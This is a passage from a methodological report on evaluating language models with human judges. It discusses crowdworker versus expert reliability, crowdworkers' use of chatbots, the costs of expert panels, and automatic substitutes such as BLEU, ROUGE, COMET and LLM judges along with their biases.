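The workshop's crowdworkers ranked a human translation below every machine translation, while the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation. Across all the translations, the workshop's ranking correlated negatively with the ranking from error marking. Most of the difference seems to come from the judges rather than the method. Professionals produced nearly the same ranking with a rating scale as with error marking, whereas crowdworkers using the same scale produced a very different one. Error marking mainly widened the gap between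 human and machine translations.

Chance may explain some of the crowdworkers' ranking, since each segment had one crowdworker's rating but three professionals', and the crowdworkers' average scores all fell between 4.83 and 5.11. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the rankings of one German translation, which linguists produced by rewording an existing human translation as much as they could. Professionals ranked it third of ten, ahead of every machine translation. Crowdworkers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations, and the workshop's own raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues infer that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. The study had 276 crowdworkers for German, and if they share that preference, adding more crowdworkers wouldn't remove it.

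Style also seems to have systematically affected the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, who missed more factual errors when a text sounded authoritative. The experiment changed the tone deliberately, so it is better evidence of style's effect than a correlation between votes and length or citations. But it is a single experiment on older models, and it is less clear how much a confident tone sways domain experts.

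Professional translators also differed in how strictly they marked. Among those marking errors in the Chinese–English translations, the most lenient deducted an average of 3.50 points per segment and the strictest 6.27. That gap is wider than the one between the best human translation (3.43) and the worst machine translation (5.85), though the translators marked different documents and some were probably harder. The differences in strictness largely cancelled out in the rankings because each translator marked all ten versions of a document. If different translators had marked different systems, those differences would have biased the rankings.

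*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of these translators of about 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese, and describes this as significantly better than agreement on rating scales. If these figures are treated as correlations, a metric measured against three translators could reach at most about 0.90 for German and 0.82 for Chinese. Even the professionals' error counts would therefore understate a very good metric's performance.

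Freitag and colleagues also resampled their data to estimate how many ratings are needed for a reliable ranking. They needed 951 ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese to order about 95% of system pairs the same way as the full data did. For a fixed number of ratings, rating three consecutive sentences from many documents worked better than rating long stretches of a few documents. These numbers don't transfer directly to other tasks, but they are far above the median of 170 outputs in Mei and colleagues' sample.

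### Crowdworkers who use language models

Answers on crowdwork platforms may not come from a person. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected a participant of using a language model if that person both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, pasted a telltale phrase from a chatbot's menu, or admitted using a model.

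On the same five-minute survey, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk showed these signs. Every participant had an approval rate above 98%, so the usual screening had not kept the suspected users out. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm their suspicions. In addition, 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some may not have been independent people. Still, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

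On Prolific, the researchers detected no AI use after only asking participants not to use it. On Mechanical Turk, they also tried disabling copy and paste. By their estimate, at least 27.5% of participants there may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless replies, such as answering an open question with "yes".

Chatbot use is harder to detect in ratings than in free-text answers, because an assessor who clicks "4" leaves no pasted text behind. Nobody has established how many assessors ask a chatbot which number to click. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether the suspected chatbot users had answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Only 67% of these users passed a reading-comprehension question, compared with 91% of other participants, although all three chatbots they tried got it right. That suggests careless clicking more than chatbot use, but careless answers are hardly better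 for a reference standard.

If assessors consult language models, the damage will be hard to see in the usual statistics. Suspected machine-written answers were more similar to each other than other answers were (average similarity of 0.54 against 0.35). Assessors who relied on the same few models would likewise tend to make the same mistakes, so their kappa would rise as the panel became less informative. An LLM judge would then also score well against the panel, partly because it was being compared with other language models.

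Researchers know that some crowdworkers use language models but have no dependable way of detecting it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, nine of whom said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 58 had done so to evaluate model outputs, and 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, so some of the others may have missed it. Unusually fast completion was one of the two most common warning signs. Yet the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using language models tended to take longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though that difference could be chance. Screening out fast workers may therefore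 miss many of the people it is meant to catch.

### When is disagreement information?

Researchers usually treat disagreement as a nuisance to remove. About 30% of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample describe how they resolved it. Of these, 38% took a majority vote, 24% averaged the ratings and 17% had the assessors reach a consensus. The opposing view, associated with Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty and later with Barbara Plank, is that disagreement carries information about the text and its readers.

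Suppose ten people rate two jokes from 1 to 5. Five find the first joke hilarious and give it a 5, while the other five find it cruel and give it a 1. Everyone gives the second joke a 3. Both jokes average 3, but only the first is likely to bring complaints. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends comparing whole distributions of ratings in such cases, for instance with the earth mover's distance, which is how far the ratings must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Every rating of the first joke has to move two points to match the second, so the distance is 2 even though the averages are equal. The comparison can also show whether the split is between groups of readers, such as younger and older people.

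The argument for resolving disagreement is that people often interpret the question differently, rather than the text. For example, one assessor marks a summary as unfaithful because it adds a true fact that wasn't in the article, while another accepts it because the fact is true. Keeping both labels would preserve a misunderstanding that a sentence in the guidelines would remove. In translation, marking errors produced more agreement than rating scales did, which suggests that detailed instructions can help.

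But narrower questions don't always produce agreement. In Xu and Malkin's study, two raters judged whether answers looked machine-written, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. Alpha was only 0.63 for how polished the answers were and 0.47 for how detailed they were, although the researchers considered these questions more objective. Assessors can also agree because they follow guidelines that reward the wrong thing, such as length.

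Disagreements about questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a legal citation exists, call for better guidelines and a final ruling, but the range of opinion is worth keeping for humour, tone, offensiveness or the appeal of a story. Many evaluations mix the two kinds of question in a single rating of "overall quality". A panel may split over a medical answer because some members dislike its blunt tone or because only one of them noticed a dangerous dose, and averaging the ratings treats these cases alike. Separate ratings for accuracy and tone would let researchers refer questions of accuracy to a pharmacist and keep the range of opinion on tone. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* adds that disagreement among experts is often more informative than apparent agreement among people who don't know enough to see the relevant distinctions.

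### Does noise in people justify using a machine?

Frequent disagreement between people does not show that a machine will judge at least as well. Feng and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the same two answers in both orders, and it gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones. The figures for their students were higher, at 14.5% and 33.2%, but they measure disagreement between two different people rather than one judge's consistency. A judge can also be consistent without judging well, since a program that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself.

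*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict in both orders in 89.4% of comparisons, but its agreement with human votes on those comparisons was low, with a kappa of 0.20. Noise in the votes probably accounts for part of the low agreement, but it would not have been visible from the judge's consistency alone.

Whether people or a machine make the smaller error depends on how many outputs researchers average over. Suppose people's ratings scatter around the right score with a standard deviation of 1 point, while a machine always rates one model exactly 0.3 points too high. On a single output, the machine's error is 0.3 and a typical human error is about 1. Over 100 outputs, the typical error of the human average falls to 1/√100, or 0.1, while the machine's stays at 0.3. The two errors are equal at about (1/0.3)² ≈ 11 outputs.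 But if the people also share a bias of 0.3 points, their average never becomes more accurate than the machine's, however many outputs they rate.

Random error shrinks this way in practice. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, measured how quickly rankings settled as more listeners took part. With five systems, about 200 listeners were enough to produce a ranking that had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the final one. With seven systems, about 100 were enough. However, the final ranking came from the same pool of listeners, so a preference they all shared could make it wrong even if it was stable.

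The best evidence for replacing human raters with automatic metrics comes from Freitag and colleagues. They compared machine translation systems using professionals' error counts as the standard, and most metrics came closer to that standard than the workshop's human raters did. But when they added human translations to the comparison, the metrics' average rank correlation with the professionals fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, and the metrics largely failed to score them higher. The researchers needed the professionals' judgements to discover both the metrics' advantage over the workshop's raters and this failure.

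Adding more model judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* tested conclusions about 23 pairs of systems for which human votes showed a clear winner. A single judge from a set of cheaper models was right about 80% of the time on average when it declared a winner. Requiring judges from different companies to agree raised this to 90%. But combining Anthropic's Haiku with Google's Flash-Lite brought no improvement, because each agreed with the human conclusion on 22 pairs and both got the same one wrong. If every pair had been equally difficult, two independent judges with one error each would have missed the same pair only one time in 23. But some pairs were probably harder than others, and a pair that misleads one judge may well mislead another.

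## What does human evaluation cost?

A reliable ranking can take thousands of ratings per system, as Freitag and colleagues found for translation. Whether a team can afford that many depends mainly on a multiplication:

cost of judging = items × models × assessors per item × time per judgement × hourly pay

*TN-Eval* (2025), a study of the notes therapists keep on their sessions, compared three notes on each of 50 conversations, one written by a therapist and two by language models. Having another therapist judge a note cost $190, time and pay together, so the judging cost 50 conversations × 3 notes × 1 judge × $190 = $28,500. The human-written notes cost another $10,300, at $206 each. The expense limited the study to 50 conversations, and the researchers warn that the two models, which scored close together, might rank in the opposite order on other data.

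Some costs hardly depend on the number of judgements. Organisers must find suitable people, write instructions and train the assessors, and some need an ethics board's approval before they start. Human evaluation can also take so long that a developer may have replaced the model before it is finished. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had twenty clinicians write rubrics for a medical note-taking system, which took 919 hours over five months.

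### Small differences are expensive

If assessors pass about half the outputs from each of two models, each pass-or-fail judgement has a variance of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With n judgements per model, the standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is √(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n).

To be significant at the 5% level, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, half of all studies would miss it by bad luck. For 80% of studies to detect it (80% power), it must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all:

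gap = 2.8 × √(0.5/n), so n = 3.92 / gap²

The table assumes that each judgement takes ten minutes, that assessors earn $50 an hour, and that one assessor judges each output.

| True gap in pass rates | Judgements per model | Hours for two models | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 | 130 | $6,500 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 | 520 | $26,000 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 | 3,270 | $163,000 |
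| 1 point | about 39,200 | 13,070 | $653,000 |

With 50 notes per model, as in *TN-Eval*, a comparison of pass rates could reliably detect only gaps of about 28 points or more. Detecting a gap half that size would require four times as many notes, which would quadruple the cost of evaluation.

Assessors' mistakes raise the cost further. If they pass 10% of bad outputs and fail 10% of good ones, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8, and the team needs about 610 judgements per model. Giving both models the same questions lowers the cost, because hard questions lower both pass rates together. If the two models' results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the team needs half as many judgements.

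Paying for more than one rating of the same output is often a poor use of money. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had crowdworkers rate the overall quality of news summaries. Differences between summaries and disagreement between crowdworkers each contributed 0.28 to the variance of the ratings. If a team can pay for 300 ratings, rating 300 summaries once each gives an average with a variance of (0.28 + 0.28)/300, or 0.0019. Rating 100 summaries three times each gives (0.28 + 0.28/3)/100, or 0.0037, twice as much. However, a team needs some repeat ratings to measure agreement, and may need more when good questions are scarcer than assessors, as they sometimes are.

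### Four thousand hours of expert time

Questions were scarce for *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation that the company Sovrano AI published in August. The company recruited 47 people with business experience in Europe, after screening their CVs and interviewing them. They wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. In one, the head of a German grocery chain must choose between opening 300 shops in Italy, entering a joint venture there, and investing at home while running a small trial in Italy. Each writer also listed five to ten things that a good answer should contain.

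Authors had to make the questions hard. One language model answered each draft question, and another checked the answers against the author's list. If the answers met more than 60% of the items on the list on average, the author had to rewrite the question or the list. This took about 30 attempts per question.

Six models then answered all 413 questions. Two experts in the relevant field graded each set of six answers without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated five qualities from 1 to 5, marked each point on the author's list as met, partly met or missed, and ranked the six answers. This took each expert about five hours per question, so the grading alone took about 4,130 hours (413 × 2 × 5), more than two years of full-time work for one person. Sovrano AI paid monthly stipends in line with early-career salaries. At $50 an hour, the grading would cost about $207,000.

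An answer counted as solving a question if it averaged at least 3 on the five qualities and met at least 60% of the items on the author's list. The table also shows ratings from an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which filled in the same forms.

| Model | Questions solved | Experts' average rating | LLM judge's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 4.11 |
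| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 2.72 |

These scores are for models from mid-2026, and the filter against easy questions lowered the scores. Experts also wrote their own answers to 33 of the questions. Under blind grading, their answers solved 92.4% of the 33, while Fable 5 solved 39.4%. This comparison probably exaggerates the experts' lead, because the same experts had written the questions and the lists and so knew what the graders would look for.

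The two expert graders often disagreed. One gave an answer to the grocery question 5 for communication and 4 for its fit with the local market, while the other gave it 2 and 1. Their scores were much closer when they used the author's list, at 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. Across the whole study, the two experts' rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.34. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the experts agreed on the order of about 67% of pairs. For rankings based on the author's list, tau was 0.43.

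Averaging over many questions still produced a clear ranking. Arnal and colleagues drew random subsets of their questions and concluded that 150 would have been more than enough to rank the six models by average rating. That would have taken 1,500 hours instead of 4,130. With all 413 questions, the least significant difference between neighbouring models in the ranking had a p-value of about one in a million. With 150 questions, a gap of the same size would have had a little over an 80% chance of being significant at the 5% level.

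The formula for pass rates gives a much larger figure, about 1,250 questions, for the 5.6-point difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in questions solved. Average ratings need fewer questions because they preserve differences that a pass-or-fail score discards, and because every model answered the same questions. But the researchers could calculate the figure of 150 for average ratings only after the experts had done the work. If two models had been half as far apart as the closest pair, the team would have needed about four times as many questions.

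The LLM judge put the models in the same order as the experts. It also agreed with individual experts more than they agreed with each other, with a tau of 0.47 for the explicit rankings. The paper attributes this to the judge's more widely spread scores, but stretching a scale doesn't change a ranking, so spread can't be the whole explanation. Noise in the experts' rankings probably contributes, because a steadier judge adds less noise. A judge that put the models in nearly the same order on every question would also do well, even if it missed the questions on which a weaker model gave the better answer.

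The judge exaggerated the differences between models. The best and worst models were 1.10 points apart in the experts' ratings and 1.82 in the judge's. Someone choosing the best model would have made the same decision with either set of ratings, but someone deciding whether a cheaper model was good enough might not have.

### The market for expert assessors

Chaganty and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $0.15 to rate a summary, typically two or three sentences long, and about $0.40 to rate and correct one. At $0.15 each, even the 19,600 judgements needed to detect a two-point gap would cost less than $3,000.

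At the other extreme, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) states that labels from oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour. It cites earlier work for the figure, most likely *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), in which 13 oncologists spent more than 130 hours on the records of 121 lung cancer patients. They identified the treatment that US guidelines recommend for each patient, which produced reference answers rather than grades of a model's outputs. At $500 an hour, 130 hours would cost $65,000, or about $540 per patient. Both papers have the same first author, so they aren't independent evidence for the price. The $500 figure is better read as an upper limit for a rare specialism than as the usual price of a doctor's time.

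Most advertised rates are much lower. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which gathers listings from dozens of platforms, showed a median of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150 on 5 December 2026. Rates differ widely between platforms: in the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card*, one advertised $300 an hour and another $24 for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October Bloomberg found offers of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Many of these advertised jobs involve producing training data, not evaluating models.

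Clients pay more than assessors receive. Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large general-purpose models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Clients therefore pay about $1.50 for every dollar a contractor earns, so an attorney earning $400 an hour would cost them about $600.

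Estimates of developers' total spending are rougher. Time magazine estimated that each major laboratory spends about $1 billion a year, according to Lu (2025) in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, a recruitment company's blog post. Forbes put the spending of the six largest Chinese laboratories with US data-labelling firms at about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. These sums mainly reflect demand for training data, but that demand also affects evaluators, who recruit many of the same people. A university team that needs lawyers for a month has to compete with companies that can offer $400 an hour.

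### Why the bill keeps growing

Assessors now read much longer outputs. A crowdworker in 2018 judged a few sentences, whereas a EuroExec grader spent five hours on six business reports. In *ProMedical* (2026), licensed physicians needed about half an hour to compare two answers to a medical question and check them against detailed criteria. As models improve, their remaining mistakes get harder to spot, so fewer people are qualified to judge the outputs, and those people charge more. The differences between leading models can also become very small.

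The effects of these changes multiply. In the earlier table, a study designed to detect a 10-point gap with ten-minute judgements at $50 an hour costs $6,500. If each judgement takes half an hour, pay rises to $150 an hour and the gap to be detected falls to five points, the cost grows by a factor of 3 × 3 × 4 = 36, to about $235,000. Such costs may partly explain why a falling share of papers includes human evaluation.

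Frequent releases add to the work because every new model needs judging. Adding a seventh model to EuroExec would take about 690 hours if the original experts were still available. Arnal and colleagues expect to lose access to them, and a new panel might be stricter or more lenient than the original. To compare the models fairly, the new panel might have to grade all seven sets of answers, which would take about 4,800 hours.

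Commercial panels can break up within days. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on professionals who train AI, describes a writer it calls Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project to write questions, model answers and marking criteria. Each task took hours. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. A client that later wanted the same people to judge a new model would have to find them again.

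### What the substitutes cost

Automatic metrics cost almost nothing to run, and Chaganty and colleagues treated them as free. But word-overlap metrics need human-written texts for comparison, and in *TN-Eval* writing a note cost more than judging one ($206 against $190). Arnal and colleagues had expert answers for only 33 of their 413 questions. Researchers can, however, reuse a written answer for every later model.

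Running an LLM judge is also cheap. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical test, used one to check the answers of 18 models against written criteria, which took 163,338 judgements. Physicians making one judgement a minute would have needed about 2,700 hours, which would have cost about 29 million yen at the study's rate of pay. The physicians in the study were paid 860,000 yen for about 80 hours of writing and reviewing cases.

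The main judge used 42.9 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost about $130 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Fees for commercial models added $60, including $28.70 for a second judge and $15 for comparing candidate judges. More than 40% of the processor time went to re-grading and runs that the researchers later replaced. These figures leave out some early trials. Longer answers slowed the judge too, from about 7,300 judgements an hour in a typical run to about 4,000.

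Staff also have to write the judge's instructions and revise them after reading its mistakes. The judge also needs a rubric, the set of criteria it scores against. Shah and colleagues put the cost of a rubric at $29.50 when a clinician wrote it and $0.02 when a language model did. Only the clinicians' rubrics had to pass a test, in which a judge using the rubric had to score the clinician's favourite note above their least favourite in all three runs. Nearly half of the 5,797 rubrics failed. Once the team had a working set, it could test seven versions of its company's product without asking clinicians to grade any of them. But median scores rose from 84% to about 95%, and at least a quarter of the notes by later versions scored 100%. Rubrics can't distinguish between notes with full marks, so the team may eventually have to pay clinicians to write stricter ones.

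The largest expense may be checking the judge against people. If a judge agrees with a human panel about 80% of the time, a team needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 human labels to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. At ten minutes per label and $50 an hour, the labels cost about $2,050. Unell and colleagues assume five minutes per label but $500 an hour, which would raise the cost to $10,250.

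A single check of an LLM judge against human labels may not cover everything the judge scores. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. Kim adds that researchers rarely justify how many labels they use for such checks.

A judge therefore saves money only if it makes enough judgements. Suppose a team spends 40 hours at $100 an hour designing a judge, then buys the 246 labels for $2,050, a total of $6,050 up front. If a human judgement costs $8.33 and one from the judge costs one cent, the team breaks even after about 730 judgements. Detecting a 10-point gap takes 780 judgements, so the team would save only about $440. For a two-point gap, human judgements would cost $163,000 and the judge about $6,250, including the up-front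 spending. But a two-point bias in the judge towards one model could create or hide that gap, and 246 labels are far too few to rule this out.

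## How do the cheaper substitutes work?

How a substitute produces its scores determines whether it has a bias of that size and which models the bias favours. The oldest substitutes count the words an output shares with a reference text, and newer ones predict human ratings or ask a language model for a verdict. All of them still use human labour, though sometimes from years earlier.

### Counting shared words

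In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM complained in *BLEU* that human evaluations of translations could take months and required labour that nobody could reuse. Developers wanted to know the effect of each day's changes. The paper proposed an automatic "understudy" that scores a machine translation by its similarity to one or more human translations.

BLEU computes precision, the share of the machine translation's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in a human translation. Each n-gram is counted at most as many times as it occurs in the single human translation where it appears most often. This rule, called clipping, stops a system from scoring well by repeating common words. If the human translation is "The cat is on the mat", an output of "the" repeated seven times has a single-word precision of 2/7 with clipping, instead of 7/7 without it.

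Very short outputs can also have high precision, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty, BP. If the output has c words and the human translation closest to it in length has r words, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. With pₙ as the clipped precision for runs of n words, the usual version is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Two years later, Lin, in *ROUGE*, made a similar argument about summaries. Even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of a 2003 summarisation contest would take more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE measures recall, so a summary loses marks for what it leaves out:

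ROUGE-N = n-grams in the human summary that the output matches / all n-grams in the human summary

Both measures can give a high score to a dangerous mistake. If the human text is "Do not take this medicine with alcohol", a system that writes "Do take this medicine with alcohol" can score higher than one that writes "You must not drink alcohol while on this medicine".

All six words of the wrong version occur in the human text, as do four of its five word pairs, three of its four three-word runs and two of its three four-word runs. Multiplying these shares gives 0.4, and the fourth root of that is 0.80. The wrong version is one word shorter than the human text, so its brevity penalty (BP) is e^(1 − 7/6), or 0.85, and its BLEU score is 0.67. The correct version shares four of its nine words and one of its eight word pairs with the human text, but no runs of three or four words, so its BLEU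 score is zero.

| Measure | Wrong near-copy | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | 0.67 | 0 |
| BLEU, runs of up to two words | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-2 (pairs) | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The inventors knew about this weakness. Lin pointed out that "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 score when the reference is "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-L, a variant that rewards words in the right order, gives the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.5. Papineni and colleagues warned that BLEU scores for single sentences would often differ from human judgements, but they expected differences in wording to cancel out over a large test set with translators of varied styles.

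But differences in wording cancel out only if every system departs from the human texts about equally often. A system that habitually rephrases will lose marks on sentence after sentence. The original BLEU experiment may show this effect. It included two human translators, one of them a native speaker of neither language. That translator scored 0.19 and the native speaker 0.26, a wider gap than the one between the worst and best machines (0.05 and 0.09). Ten judges who knew Chinese and English found no significant difference between the two people's translations. Ten others, who rated only how well the English read, preferred the native speaker's, as BLEU did.

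People still have to write the texts used for comparison, and the score depends on how many there are. Papineni and colleagues gave one human translator's work 0.35 when they compared it with four other translations and 0.26 when they compared it with two.

### Learning from past ratings

A metric could treat paraphrases more fairly if it compared meanings instead of words. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a metric for translation. It uses a multilingual language model to convert the original, the machine translation and a human translation each into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, even in different languages. The metric multiplies and subtracts the embeddings number by number to measure how they differ, and a small neural network uses the results to predict a human rating.

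Training requires translations that people have already rated. The program repeatedly adjusts the network, and the language model beneath it, to shrink the average squared error:

error = average of (predicted rating − human rating)²

After training, COMET can rate translations that no person has seen. Another version learns from comparisons between translations instead. Its training moves the embedding of the better translation closer to the embeddings of the original text and the human translation, and moves the embedding of the worse one further away.

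Rei and colleagues trained versions of a translation metric on different human data. One was trained on 173,000 machine translations that people had corrected, and it predicted how much correction a text would need. Another was trained on only 12,000 translated customer-support messages in which trained annotators had marked errors, yet it did about as well on most translations out of English. More human data doesn't necessarily make a better metric, although these two datasets also covered different subjects and languages.

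A learned metric can be much less reliable on texts unlike the human-rated ones it was trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) had linguists with medical experience mark errors in biomedical translations, producing about 25,000 judgements in 11 language pairs. Learned metrics beat word-overlap metrics by much less on these texts than on the news and other material in the usual tests, though COMET, a learned metric, was still the best one they tried.

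Retraining COMET with biomedical ratings raised its correlation with human judgements of single sentences (Kendall's tau) from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000. Training the underlying language model on more biomedical text did not help COMET, though it did help a metric that had never been trained on ratings. The weakness therefore seems to come from the ratings. Fixing it means hiring raters again, and these linguists earned $27.50 to $37.50 an hour.

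Human ratings also become outdated. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) notes that most of the available training data consists of ratings from 0 to 100, a method that the Workshop on Machine Translation has since replaced with error marking. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that COMET-22 was trained largely on the workshop's ratings from 2017 to 2019. When the workshop chose harder texts and less familiar languages in 2025, learned metrics did worse on single segments than chrF, which only counts shared runs of characters. Alon Lavie told Slator, a translation-industry news site, that COMET had absorbed the biases of its older training data. This explanation is plausible, but in their own paper the organisers call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

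Researchers can use human ratings to choose among existing metrics instead of training one from scratch. *AutoMetrics* (2025) describes a program that generates many candidate metrics for a task, including rubrics for LLM judges, and then weights them using regression on human ratings.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

A developer can set up an LLM judge without first collecting ratings, by describing the task in plain language. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this approach. In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Comparing every pair among n models takes n(n − 1)/2 verdicts per question, which is 15 for six models and 1,081 for 47.

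Scoring each answer on its own would take only 47 verdicts. But small differences between answers may disappear, because many answers get the same mark. Scores can also shift when a developer changes the judge model.

Token probabilities can recover some of the lost detail. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Just before the judge writes its score, a program can read the probability of each possible score and use these probabilities as weights to average the scores. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 3 with probability 0.2, a 4 with probability 0.5 and a 5 with probability 0.3. The average is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.1. If the probabilities for a second answer are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, its average is 3.7. The most likely score is 4 for both answers, but the averages differ. G-Eval, a method from 2023, scores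 texts this way.

Some commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, but developers can ask for the score several times and average the replies. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a translation judge, GEMBA V2, that scores each segment ten times. Averaging repeated scores, like averaging over assessors, reduces random variation but not bias.

TransRubric, a rubric-based judge that Tencent describes in *Hy-MT3* (2026), has a language model check a translation against a list of criteria. The model lists each error with its type and severity, then scores the translation from 0 to 100. In a test against human ratings, TransRubric scored 0.832 on a combined measure, barely above the 0.830 of another judge that used the same Gemini model. Its main benefit is showing developers which kinds of error a system makes.

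An LLM judge's list of errors can be wrong even when its score is reasonable. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the best LLM judges of 2025 scored between 9% and 13% at locating the errors that people had marked, while human annotators scored 47%. The measure penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

Choosing the judge's instructions still usually takes human ratings. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) set out to build a translation judge as cheaply as possible. It asks OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for a score without any reasoning or list of errors, and it used 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens to cover a whole official test set. They chose the wording using earlier human annotations of translations into Chinese and German, measuring how well each set of instructions separated good translations from bad ones at every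 possible pass mark. A perfect judge would always score a good translation above a bad one, while guessing would do so half the time.

Garland and Berger had no human ratings for Northern Sámi, and neither of them spoke the language. They took 2,000 pieces of Northern Sámi text and damaged half of them with random omissions, additions and punctuation errors. They admit that this is nowhere near a real dataset. A judge that notices scrambled text may still miss a fluent mistranslation, so people who know the language would have to check it.

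### Position, length and self-preference

An LLM judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 with pairs of answers that the same model had written to the same question. When they swapped the order, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first for 75% of pairs. The test was deliberately hard, since some of the paired answers were almost equally good.

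Model judges have since become more consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict in almost nine out of ten comparisons when the order of the answers was reversed, though those pairs came from different systems and were probably easier to tell apart. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that order still affects verdicts when the answers are close in quality.

Swapping the order of the answers removes most of the effect of a judge's position bias. The cautious method is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Otherwise, the result is a tie. This doubles the cost and produces many ties between similar models. With a large test set, choosing the order at random is cheaper. If two models are equally good and the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time, each model wins 60% of comparisons when it comes first and 40% when it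 comes second, which averages 50%.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position. To measure this bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list, and inserted the rephrased items above the originals. This made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version for 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 preferred it for two.

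Researchers can also correct for length statistically. They add a term to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the probability that A beats B becomes:

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × d))

Here a and b are the models' strengths, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and g is how much length affects the verdicts. The researchers estimate all of these from the verdicts and then rank the models by strength alone. But a longer answer may win because it explains more, and the correction would then remove some credit for real merit along with the bias.

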